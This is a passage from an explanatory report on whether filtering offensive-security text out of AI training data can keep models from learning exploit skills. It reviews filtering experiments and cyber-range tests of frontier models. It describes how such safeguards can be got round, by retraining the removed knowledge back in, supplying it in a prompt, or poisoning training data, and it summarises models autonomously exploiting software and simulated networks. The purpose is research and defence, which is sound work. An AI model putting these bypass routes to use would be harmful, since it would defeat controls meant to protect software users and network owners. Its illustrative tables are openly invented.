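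But Anthropic doesn't extend that argument to exploits. It describes exploit development and penetration testing as part of security professionals' daily work, and it blocks them on Fable 5 only until it can better limit access to trusted users. It also concedes that defenders regularly use some techniques even in the prohibited class. It argues that most users can do without these skills, which is a weaker claim than saying defenders as a whole can.

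How much defenders would lose depends largely on the task. They seldom need an exploit to repair a flaw, but choosing which of hundreds of crashes to repair first is much harder without one. That choice matters more as AI tools report flaws faster than people can fix them. It would matter less if patches became equally quick to produce, but the PHP fix took a dedicated group about ten weeks.

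## How is training data filtered by subject, and what have experiments found?

Alibaba hasn't described how it sorted its data, but several research groups have published their methods step by step. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. The researchers removed text on dual-use biology from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and a developer could apply the same steps to security text.

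### From a definition to a filtered dataset

A developer first has to define the unwanted category precisely enough for a program to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues based their definition on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test that researchers released in 2024 to measure hazardous knowledge in language models. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026). The biology questions cover facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what someone would need for a biological weapon. They come with a collection of 24,453 research papers on the same topics, and the filter was meant to remove text that resembled those papers.

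Developers of biological models can sometimes use a simpler rule. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Such a rule requires little judgment because a genome normally comes with the name of its species, whereas security documents have no comparable label.

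A classifier also needs examples of what to keep, and O'Brien and colleagues used 66,360 papers on general biology. Nearly all the examples, both those to keep and those to remove, were scientific papers, so a classifier trained on them alone might have missed the same facts in a news story. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and had a larger model label about 75,000 ordinary web documents. They also included WMDP's collection of offensive cybersecurity text among the examples to keep, so their filter learned to keep hacking material.

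Running a classifier over hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of computing, so the researchers screened them by keyword first. A language model extracted technical terms from the hazardous papers and rechecked each one. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences were in hazardous papers rather than general biology, which left 6,178 terms. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks.

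In a test, the list flagged 98 per cent of the target documents (its recall), but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were targets (its precision). More than a third of the test documents were targets. Targets are surely much rarer on the web, so the list's precision must be lower there.

Keywords can also have more than one meaning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of "virus", which can belong to virology or computer security depending on the words around it. *Position* (2026) says that keyword lists are better suited to removing specific facts and events than abstract concepts or viewpoints, which require a trained classifier. The paper mainly warns that censors could use the same tools to remove unwelcome history.

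The classifier reads each remaining document and estimates the probability that it is about the target subject. O'Brien and colleagues used a small language model designed for analysing text. They split long documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. A similar rule for security text would discard a long defensive write-up because one passage contained an exploit.

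The threshold is the score at which the developer removes a document. At a threshold of 0.5, the combined keyword list and classifier removed 2.02 per cent of the documents in the last part of pretraining, when developers typically use higher-quality text. Lowering the threshold to 0.0105 increased the share removed to 4.96 per cent.

A developer can replace the documents it removes with others. For that last part of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues substituted documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the model was still trained on a normal amount of science. They also tried adding documents with deliberately false biology to confuse the model. This failed and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

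The last step is to compare models trained with and without the filter, because a good result for the classifier alone is not enough. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found this at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, which compared six ways of detecting text about CBRN weapons. One used a "canary" model trained on harmful text, and flagged any document that the canary predicted much better than an ordinary model did.

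Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written set of rules, did best in the team's classifier test. It had an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect) but was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. However, when the team filtered training data with the two together, the resulting model showed slightly more knowledge of CBRN weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked better. The team attributes this to differences between the test documents, which a language model had written, and real web pages.

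### A worked calculation

Suppose a developer has 10 billion documents, of which 10 million are about offensive security, 50 million are about defensive security, and the other 9.94 billion are about something else.

The total amount of security text in this invented dataset is realistic. *RedSage* (2026) describes using the same procedure to collect security text for training instead of removing it. A classifier searched a web dataset of about 15 trillion tokens and found about 125 million security documents containing 89.8 billion tokens, or 0.6 per cent of the dataset's tokens. Security documents also make up 0.6 per cent of the invented dataset, though the split between offence and defence is a guess.

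The classifier catches 95 per cent of the offensive documents, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the defensive ones and 0.1 per cent of the rest. The share of its removals that are on target is:

9.5 million / (9.5 million + 5 million + 9.94 million) = 39 per cent

The table compares this standard with one that requires the classifier to be more certain before it removes anything, and with one that lets it be less certain. All the error rates are invented.

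| | Original threshold | Stricter: removes only near-certain cases | Looser: removes anything doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive documents removed | 9.5 million (95%) | 8 million (80%) | 9.9 million (99%) |
| Defensive documents removed | 5 million (10%) | 1 million (2%) | 15 million (30%) |
| Other documents removed | 9.94 million (0.1%) | 0.99 million (0.01%) | 99.4 million (1%) |
| Share of removals on target | 39% | 80% | 8% |
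| Offensive documents left in | 500,000 | 2 million | 100,000 |

The looser standard removes nearly all the offensive material, but also almost a third of the defensive material. The stricter one saves 4 million defensive documents, but leaves four times as much offensive material in the data.

At the original threshold, the filter wrongly removes 9.94 million ordinary documents and 5 million defensive ones. Removing ordinary documents is the most common mistake but probably the least harmful, because they are only one in a thousand of their kind and losing them would hardly affect the model. The defensive documents are a tenth of all those in the training data. A company that promises to keep defensive knowledge should therefore measure how much of its defensive text survived, because overall precision mostly reflects the loss of other documents.

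The calculation also shows why a high F1 score can mislead. At the original threshold, the classifier's F1 score is only 0.55 on this dataset, but it would be 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of offensive and ordinary documents.

### Synthetic text and practice tasks

Developers also train models on synthetic text, which another model writes, usually starting from real "seed" documents. They can filter the seeds before any text is written. *MiST* (2026), which describes a security model, filtered its seeds to keep its tests fair. It compared them with about 467,000 distinct 13-token sequences from the test material and removed seeds that overlapped with test questions.

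A company could screen its seeds for exploits in the same way. It would also have to check the finished text, because the model that writes it may add details about attacks from its own training.

Reinforcement-learning tasks should be easier to sort than web pages, because there are far fewer of them and the verifier shows whether a task rewards causing a crash, writing a working patch or stealing a secret. A developer can drop the tasks that reward stealing secrets without using a classifier.

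The experiments below all filtered pretraining text. If Alibaba only dropped attack exercises from post-training, they tell us little about Qwen4-Max.

### How much knowledge does filtering remove?

Few research groups can afford to train models from scratch to test a filter. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* were done under a computing contract worth $476,000. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the paper, said the big AI companies have the resources for such work but reveal little about pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of worries about copyright.

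*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) also use filtering, but mainly as a baseline for another method, which confines what a model learns about a subject to parts of the model that can be removed.

| Experiment | Largest model | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Dual-use biology |
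| Chen and colleagues | Undisclosed ("medium") | CBRN weapons |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp |

O'Brien and colleagues had to fix WMDP's biology test before using it, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the questions right, while random guessing among the four options gets 25 per cent. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. On the rest, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 43.0 per cent, and a model trained on data filtered by keywords alone scored 35.4 per cent.

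The researchers also used a harder format that doesn't show the model the options together, so it can't answer by elimination. In this format, filtering lowered the score from 36.3 to 24.4 per cent, which is no better than chance. This result is probably a better measure of the model's knowledge than the first.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance:

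(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33 per cent

On the same scale, the multiple-choice result in *Deep Ignorance* is a reduction of about 42 per cent, so the results of the two experiments are closer than they look. By this measure, more than half of the knowledge remained in both experiments.

Rathi and Radford removed medical text from training data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small for a meaningful test of real dangers. When they removed whole documents, their largest filtered model predicted medical writing only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth as much computation. The filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

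### What do the models lose besides the target?

Filtering caused little or no measured loss of general skills in these experiments. In *Deep Ignorance*, the average score on four general tests was 56.1 per cent without filtering, 55.5 per cent with the keyword filter, and 57.9 per cent when the classifier double-checked removals in the last part of pretraining. Differences this small could easily have causes other than the filter. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose.

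Filtering out one subject tends to damage a model's performance in neighbouring subjects. When Chen and colleagues set their filter too aggressively, it mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford's filters slightly weakened biology but did not affect the other sciences. After Shilov and colleagues removed Wikipedia's biology articles, their model became worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

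Defensive security is the subject most closely related to offensive security, so it is where a filter like Alibaba's would be most likely to weaken a model. Good scores on general knowledge or everyday programming wouldn't rule this out.

Filtering can also interfere with refusal training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused non-medical questions almost as often as medical ones.

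### Removing single tokens

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only a few lines are dangerous, and it misses dangerous lines in documents that otherwise look harmless. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from short phrases quoted in the English documents it was trained on.

They therefore tried filtering individual tokens. One version lets the model read an unwanted token but never trains it to predict that token. The other also replaces the token with a blank, so the model can't read it. In a write-up of the photo app's flaw, this method could filter out the lines that take over the phone and keep the explanation of the missing size check.

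Blanking out medical tokens was far more effective than removing documents. An unfiltered model could match the medical predictions of the largest token-filtered model with 7,000 times less computing, and those of the largest document-filtered model with 30 times less. For the same loss of medical skill, token filtering also did less damage to the model's biology skills. The token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more harmless requests.

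Rathi and Radford deliberately introduced errors into the labels and found that even a few made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by removing more tokens, but this made the model worse at everything. They also caution that their classifier finds text *about* a subject, which may not be the text that teaches a model to do something dangerous. They say this kind of filtering is hard to get right, particularly for dual-use information.

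### Confining a subject to removable parts

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one set of skills. The alternative is to let the model learn the subject but store that knowledge where the developer can delete it.

Shilov and colleagues reserved a small group of parameters for biology in a model trained on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology updated only those parameters during training. For some other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. At the end, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

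This removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did, for any given level of general knowledge. But it also slowed learning by an amount equivalent to wasting about 5 per cent of the computing.

The method is also less affected by documents that the labelling misses. Once the reserved parameters specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes them too. In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on about 1 million Spanish tokens.

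Roland and colleagues gave each of four subjects its own removable module. After a single training run, a developer could switch the modules on or off in 16 combinations, for instance to provide the cybersecurity module only to a security firm. When the training data was labeled accurately, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the data.

With half the labels missing, deleting modules removed knowledge of the unwanted subjects much more effectively than filtering. The filtered model predicted text on those subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 per cent of its training, while the model with deleted modules only matched one that had completed 60 per cent. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the module method in any Claude model.

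Moving knowledge is harder after a model has learned it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt with mixture-of-experts models, the type Qwen4-Max belongs to. The researchers tried to move hazardous biology knowledge into separate "experts", the parts such a model switches between, and then deleted those experts. Between 30.5 and 36.6 points of the WMDP biology score remained in the rest of the model, and the researchers needed a further clean-up step to remove them.

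*DETER* (2026) proposes pausing pretraining at regular intervals for a few steps that suppress what the model has learned from documents on the unwanted subject. The paper argues that text that passes a filter can still teach the subject, and that stricter filtering makes the model lose wanted skills too.

### Can someone train the knowledge back in?

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtering withstands fine-tuning by training their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology over 10,000 steps. These models resisted relearning the subject for more than ten times as long as models protected only by the best post-training methods. The post-training methods could also fail by accident, because fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo them. The same fine-tuning had no such effect on the filtered models.

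Other experiments suggest that filtering's advantage over unlearning varies. Shilov and colleagues compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. The unlearned model needed 13 million tokens of biology and an equal amount of other text to recover fully, while the filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology, well over half of the roughly 137 million in the original training data. The version with deleted parameters needed 92 million, about the same as a model trained on more strictly filtered data.

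Rathi and Radford found a much narrower gap between document filtering and unlearning. Their largest model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as an unlearned model. The largest model trained with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as many.

Even the result in *Deep Ignorance* is less secure than it sounds. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that running it for a few thousand more steps would cost very little. They expect finding good training material to be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous biological data would probably be harder to assemble.

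That obstacle looks smaller in security. *RedSage* collected security text from the public web and, after removing duplicates and trimming, kept 11.7 billion tokens, nearly 40 times as much as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. Much of it is presumably defensive or general, but an attacker could use a similar classifier to pick out the offensive material.

### Can a prompt supply what the filter removed?

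A user may be able to get around filtering without retraining the model, by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of hazardous biology papers, then tested models on each question with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary, because they could use facts they had not learned in training.

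Another safeguard, circuit breaking, did better on this test. It is a form of post-training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, making such text harder for the model to use even when it is in the prompt. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected the models against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

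The danger depends on what help the user needs beyond the document itself. Someone who can find a document and put it in a prompt can also read it, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, so the model may add little. The model would add more if it could turn a long technical text into working code for someone who couldn't understand the text.

The same weakness could help defenders. A company that runs a filtered model on its own machines could give only trusted customers access to a database of the missing material.

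In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien warned that filtering alone cannot make open-weight models safe, because attackers can supply the missing data. O'Brien also predicted that aggressive filtering will stop working as models become more capable.

### Does filtering work on larger models?

Qwen4-Max has about 350 times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. Roland and colleagues found the same across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text, while a large one learns more that is specific to a subject and so loses more when that subject is missing from its training data.

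However, both groups compared filtered models with unfiltered ones of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The absolute level matters more for judging misuse, because an attacker's use of a model depends on what it can do, however much filtering has weakened it.

Larger models may also learn more from the material a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious documents in the training data. The number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, so a larger model would need a more accurate filter for the same protection. The comparison is loose, because teaching a model one bad behavior is probably easier than teaching it a whole subject. But Rathi and Radford think it possible that a very capable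 model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

At this scale, even the few offensive documents that remain can add up to a lot of text. In the worked calculation, 500,000 of them survived the original threshold. If they were as long, on average, as the documents that *RedSage*'s classifier found, they would contain about 360 million tokens. That is more than O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to teach their filtered models hazardous biology, though in pretraining those tokens would be spread among trillions of others.

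### How much of the evidence is about cybersecurity?

Most of the evidence comes from biology and medicine. Roland and colleagues ran the experiment closest to what Alibaba described, because cybersecurity was one of the four subjects they removed. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, and used about 40 million tokens of academic papers for the cybersecurity part.

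The experiment treated security as a single subject and removed defensive material along with offensive material, so it did not attempt Alibaba's separation of the two. The main results are averages over several subjects, and the results for security may have differed from those for virology or nuclear physics. The experiment also measured only how well the models predicted text. A model that predicts security papers poorly can still find a flaw in a program because it has learned from ordinary code.

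There is no good equivalent of WMDP's biology material for cybersecurity. The test has a cybersecurity section with its own collection of documents for researchers to remove, and in theory a model that never saw those documents should do little better than guess. *SHRED* (2026) tested this assumption by searching the matching collection for a keyword from each correct answer. It found one for 92.9 per cent of the biology answers but only 46.1 per cent of the cybersecurity answers, and many of those matches were coincidences. A developer who trained a classifier on the cybersecurity collection would therefore be starting from poor examples.

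Some of the questions have little to do with attacks. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reviewed 128 of them and judged 20 harmless, such as one asking which command changes a file's permissions. The paper estimated that the model it tested, which initially scored 58 per cent, would still score about 30 per cent if it lost all the dangerous knowledge and kept the rest.

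## Can a model learn to attack without being shown attacks?

Biology filters withhold facts that a model would struggle to work out for itself. But a model that can read a program's source code already has many of the facts it needs to attack that program. It still needs skill, and the main objection to Alibaba's approach is that models gain much of that skill from ordinary coding practice.

### The argument from general coding skill

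The objection has three premises:

1. Writing an exploit mostly takes the ability to read code, to reason about what a program will do with strange input, and to keep going through a long series of failures.
2. General coding training improves all of these abilities.
3. A company that wants to sell a coding model won't give up that training.

If they are true, a developer can remove every attack document and exercise and still get a model that attacks fairly well. For example, the model could use what it learned from fixing crashes to attack the photo app.

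The third premise applies to Alibaba, which advertises Qwen4-Max for coding and long professional tasks. The second premise is widely accepted. Meta, for instance, writes in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) that strong coding models may also be able to automate offensive or defensive security tasks.

The first premise is the most doubtful. People who write exploits also rely on techniques that took decades to invent, and a model that had never read about them would have to reinvent them. Still, knowledge alone doesn't make a good attacker. Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the model scored over 85 per cent on tests of security knowledge, but its strong gains in practical challenges were mostly on the easy ones. Nova probably lacked general ability more than knowledge, though this doesn't show that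 a more able model could do without the knowledge.

### How did Claude Mythos Preview learn to attack?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have its security skills. They say the skills emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

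Anthropic tested whether the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, could write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

Anthropic also runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they cause on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to a complete takeover. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview completely took over ten fully patched programs.

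A model might do well on known flaws by remembering published solutions, so Carlini and colleagues also had Mythos Preview look for unknown ones. They gave the model a program's source code and told it to find a vulnerability, on a machine cut off from the internet. One flaw it found was 27 years old and had never been reported, so the model can't have memorised it.

Mythos Preview could still have learned the attack methods from its training data. In one case, it found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system by itself and used it to take over a server. The attack used return-oriented programming, which makes a program run fragments of its own code in a new order. Researchers have published explanations of this method since 2007, and the model's training data probably included some of them.

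"Not explicitly trained" is a weaker claim than "never shown attacks", since ordinary web text includes exploit write-ups. How far Anthropic's account counts against Alibaba depends on which data Alibaba removed. If Alibaba only dropped attack exercises from post-training, Mythos Preview is strong evidence that a model can become an excellent attacker without them. If Alibaba filtered write-ups out of pretraining, Mythos Preview is much weaker evidence, because it presumably trained on them.

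Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic's account of how it trained the model. However, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar view from testing a rival model, GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute sees attack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent.

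The institute published that result about three weeks after Anthropic announced its model. If attack skill follows from general ability, two companies would be likely to reach the same level at about the same time. But that could also happen if both had begun training on attack exercises.

### Why might exploit skill appear suddenly?

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Alibaba wants this same balance of skills, but it disappeared with the next large gain in ability. Epoch AI, a research group, compared about fifteen security benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

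Simple arithmetic may explain part of this. Suppose a patch takes three steps and an exploit takes ten, and the model has the same chance p of getting each step right. The chance of completing a task of n steps is then:

success = pⁿ

| Chance of getting each step right | Patch (3 steps) | Exploit (10 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |

The numbers are invented, and real steps differ in difficulty. But the table shows how a general improvement can double a model's success at patching while multiplying its success at exploits by twelve.

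This complicates the test suggested earlier for Qwen4-Max. A good CyberGym score and a poor ExploitGym score would fit a successful filter, but they would equally fit an unfiltered model that isn't yet reliable enough for long tasks. In the second case, the next Qwen model might close the gap even if the training data stayed the same.

### The UK's simulated networks

The AI Security Institute also tests whether models can attack whole networks, using simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network with a planted way in, and a full attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, the institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It averaged 22 steps per run, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview completed twice as many runs, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI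 Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

On 1 December, the institute published results from a much harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The models had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the Windows systems in the research division. They started without login details on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common attack tools.

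| Range | Model | Complete runs | Median time and cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer.

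Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in a well-run company. The models' safeguards were off, and no security staff watched for intruders. The institute had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they began with more access than intended. But the models had no internet access, and the small network offered fewer ways in than most real ones.

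The models' methods give some support to the argument from general skill. According to the institute, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. Zorz reports that their work drew on network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. Ordinary engineering textbooks cover these subjects, and a filter for attack material would leave most of those books in the training data.

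But the test can't show where the skill came from, because the institute tested finished models. OpenAI might have trained GPT-6.2 Astra on thousands of attack exercises or on none, and either could have led to twelve successes out of twelve. The older model's failure doesn't show where the skill came from either, because the models may differ in many ways besides their training data.

### Does defensive training also teach attack?

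A more direct test would train a model only on finding and fixing flaws, then check whether its exploit scores rise. Some existing security training combines attack and defence. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), for example, describes a method that attacks test applications and turns each confirmed attack into two training examples, one for attack and one for defence. This shows that one flaw can easily provide both kinds of example, but the researchers trained a model on both together, so the work doesn't show whether learning one skill improves the other.

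Comparisons between models give weaker evidence. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra the best model for software engineering to date, and the security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it was also a much better attacker than GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate on real software and hardware rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

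Coding and attack skill rose together, but a new model usually improves at many things at once. To learn whether coding scores predict attack scores, researchers would need to compare many models, including some that code unusually well for their general ability. If those models were also unusually good at attacks, coding skill would be the likely cause.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an older study of weaker models, supports the same conclusion. It found that models trained to reason at length did better on security challenges than those that weren't, and that poor tool use severely limited attacks. Developers improve reasoning and tool use for many purposes unrelated to security.

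Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters from the American company Reflection AI, may be the closest real example of Alibaba's approach. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection excluded collections of exploits, malware source code and attackers' working methods from the training data. Beam was competent on 50 tasks from Irregular, though with clear limits, so some attack skill evidently survived the exclusion. Only a comparison with a copy trained on the unfiltered data could show how much was lost.

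### What could filtering still achieve?

Even if a model's ability to attack comes mostly from general skill, lacking one technique can stop it from completing an attack. In the invented ten-step exploit described earlier, the model has a 90 per cent chance of success at each step. If a filter removes the technique needed for one step and the chance of success there drops to 10 per cent, the chance of completing the exploit falls from 35 to about 4 per cent, though the model may be just as good at programming as before.

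An attacker can respond by making more attempts. If the attempts are independent, the average number needed for one success is one divided by the chance of success, so it rises from about 3 to about 26. At $168 per attempt, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra success on Zero Energy, the average cost of one success would rise from about $480 to about $4,300, which might deter a casual attacker but not a criminal gang.

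Repeated failures on someone else's network may alert its defenders, but an attacker who practises on their own copy of the photo app can fail as often as they like. Filtering gives much better protection if the model has no chance of passing the missing step, because then no number of attempts will help.

Specialised material may also add a lot to general skill. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that relays OpenAI's figures, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on a test called ExploitBench but only 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws from published exploits, in which case removing those exploits from the training data would lower its score on the older flaws. The newer flaws may also be harder. In either case, 39 per cent on flaws that recent suggests considerable skill that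 doesn't depend on remembering solutions.

A partial loss of skill could matter most for people who can't attack without help. An expert can finish an exploit that a model leaves nine-tenths done, but a beginner can only crash the app with it. This protection weakens as models improve. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a system remotely, left it to work overnight, and had a working exploit the next morning. The AI Security Institute didn't measure how much a model helps beginners in its Zero Energy tests.

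Filtering might at least delay the spread of a dangerous skill. The AI Security Institute measures progress by the length of the security tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, judged by how long human experts would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a filter divided that length by k, and filtered models then improved at the same rate as others, the delay would be:

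delay = 4.7 months × log₂(k)

A filter that halved the length would set a model back 4.7 months, and one that cut it to a quarter would set the model back 9.4 months. Newer models have outpaced that estimate, so the real delay would probably be shorter. A delay of a few months could still be useful if defenders used it for patching, but it is much less than a permanent loss of skill.

### Facts that a model can't work out

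A model can't deduce some facts, such as the default password for a particular brand of security camera or which old machine a factory still uses to control its pumps. If a filter removed such details from the training data, better coding skill couldn't make up for the loss.

The gap is smaller when the attacker has a copy of the software. In the FreeBSD case, Mythos Preview needed two values that identified the target server. It found that another feature of the software would reveal enough to work them out, without a login. It can also reconstruct plausible source code from a program whose source is secret. Details of this kind are in the software itself, so a model can still find them after documents about them are removed from its training data.

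Many other product details are easy to remove from training data, but they are also on the web, which agents can often search. This weakens filtering where it would otherwise be strongest. O'Brien and colleagues found much the same in biology, where their filtered models did well once the missing information was in the prompt.

In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), researchers gave models different amounts of public information about a known flaw and asked them to write exploits. The sources included the flaw's CVE description, a government database entry, security advisories and related files on the code-sharing site GitHub. Even if a developer removed all of this from the training data, an agent could still find it in minutes.

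Web search helps an agent only if it can identify what information it is missing and recognise the answer, which is harder in a subject absent from its training data. It may also find a description of a technique but still need practice to use it. A developer that provides the search tool can block certain websites or watch for suspicious searches, but not when someone runs a downloaded copy of the model. Neither Mythos Preview's search for unknown flaws nor the Zero Energy attacks relied on the internet, so web access would add to what those models could already do.

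### What result would settle the question?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filtering training data an effective measure against some unwanted capabilities. To learn whether attack skill is one of them, a developer could train four versions of the same model: one on all the data, one without attack write-ups in pretraining, one without attack exercises in post-training, and one without either. Testers would turn off refusals and test each version on software flaws discovered after the training data was collected, so that no version could have been trained on the answers.

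The invented scores below show what different results would mean.

| Version | Finding and patching flaws | Writing exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 80% | 40% |
| Filtered, if filtering works | 78% | 8% |
| Filtered, if general coding skill is enough | 79% | 36% |
| Filtered, if defence and attack can't be separated | 50% | 8% |

Only the second row would support what Alibaba appears to want. Even then, the testers should repeat the exploit tasks with web access and many more attempts. If the filtered model's score rose from 8 to 35 per cent, the filter would have made attacks slower and more expensive without preventing them. The testers should also repeat the experiment with larger models. If the gap shrank as models became more capable, a developer couldn't count on the filter working for its next flagship model.

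Small models are a poor choice for this experiment, even though they are cheap to train. Opus 4.6 was good at programming and still had a success rate near zero at developing exploits by itself. If the unfiltered model scores zero, the filtered one can't score lower, so researchers can't measure the effect of filtering. They therefore need either a model close to Mythos Preview's level, which few companies could afford to train four times, or a test that gives credit for partial progress, like Anthropic's, which grades crashes on five levels.

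## How do Anthropic, OpenAI and Google limit dual-use cyber skills?

With their strongest models, Anthropic and OpenAI mainly control who can use offensive cyber skills, rather than filtering training data to keep the models from learning them. Anthropic has also tried to limit the skills themselves in some less powerful models, which is the closest published parallel to what Alibaba says it did.

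### One Claude model under two names

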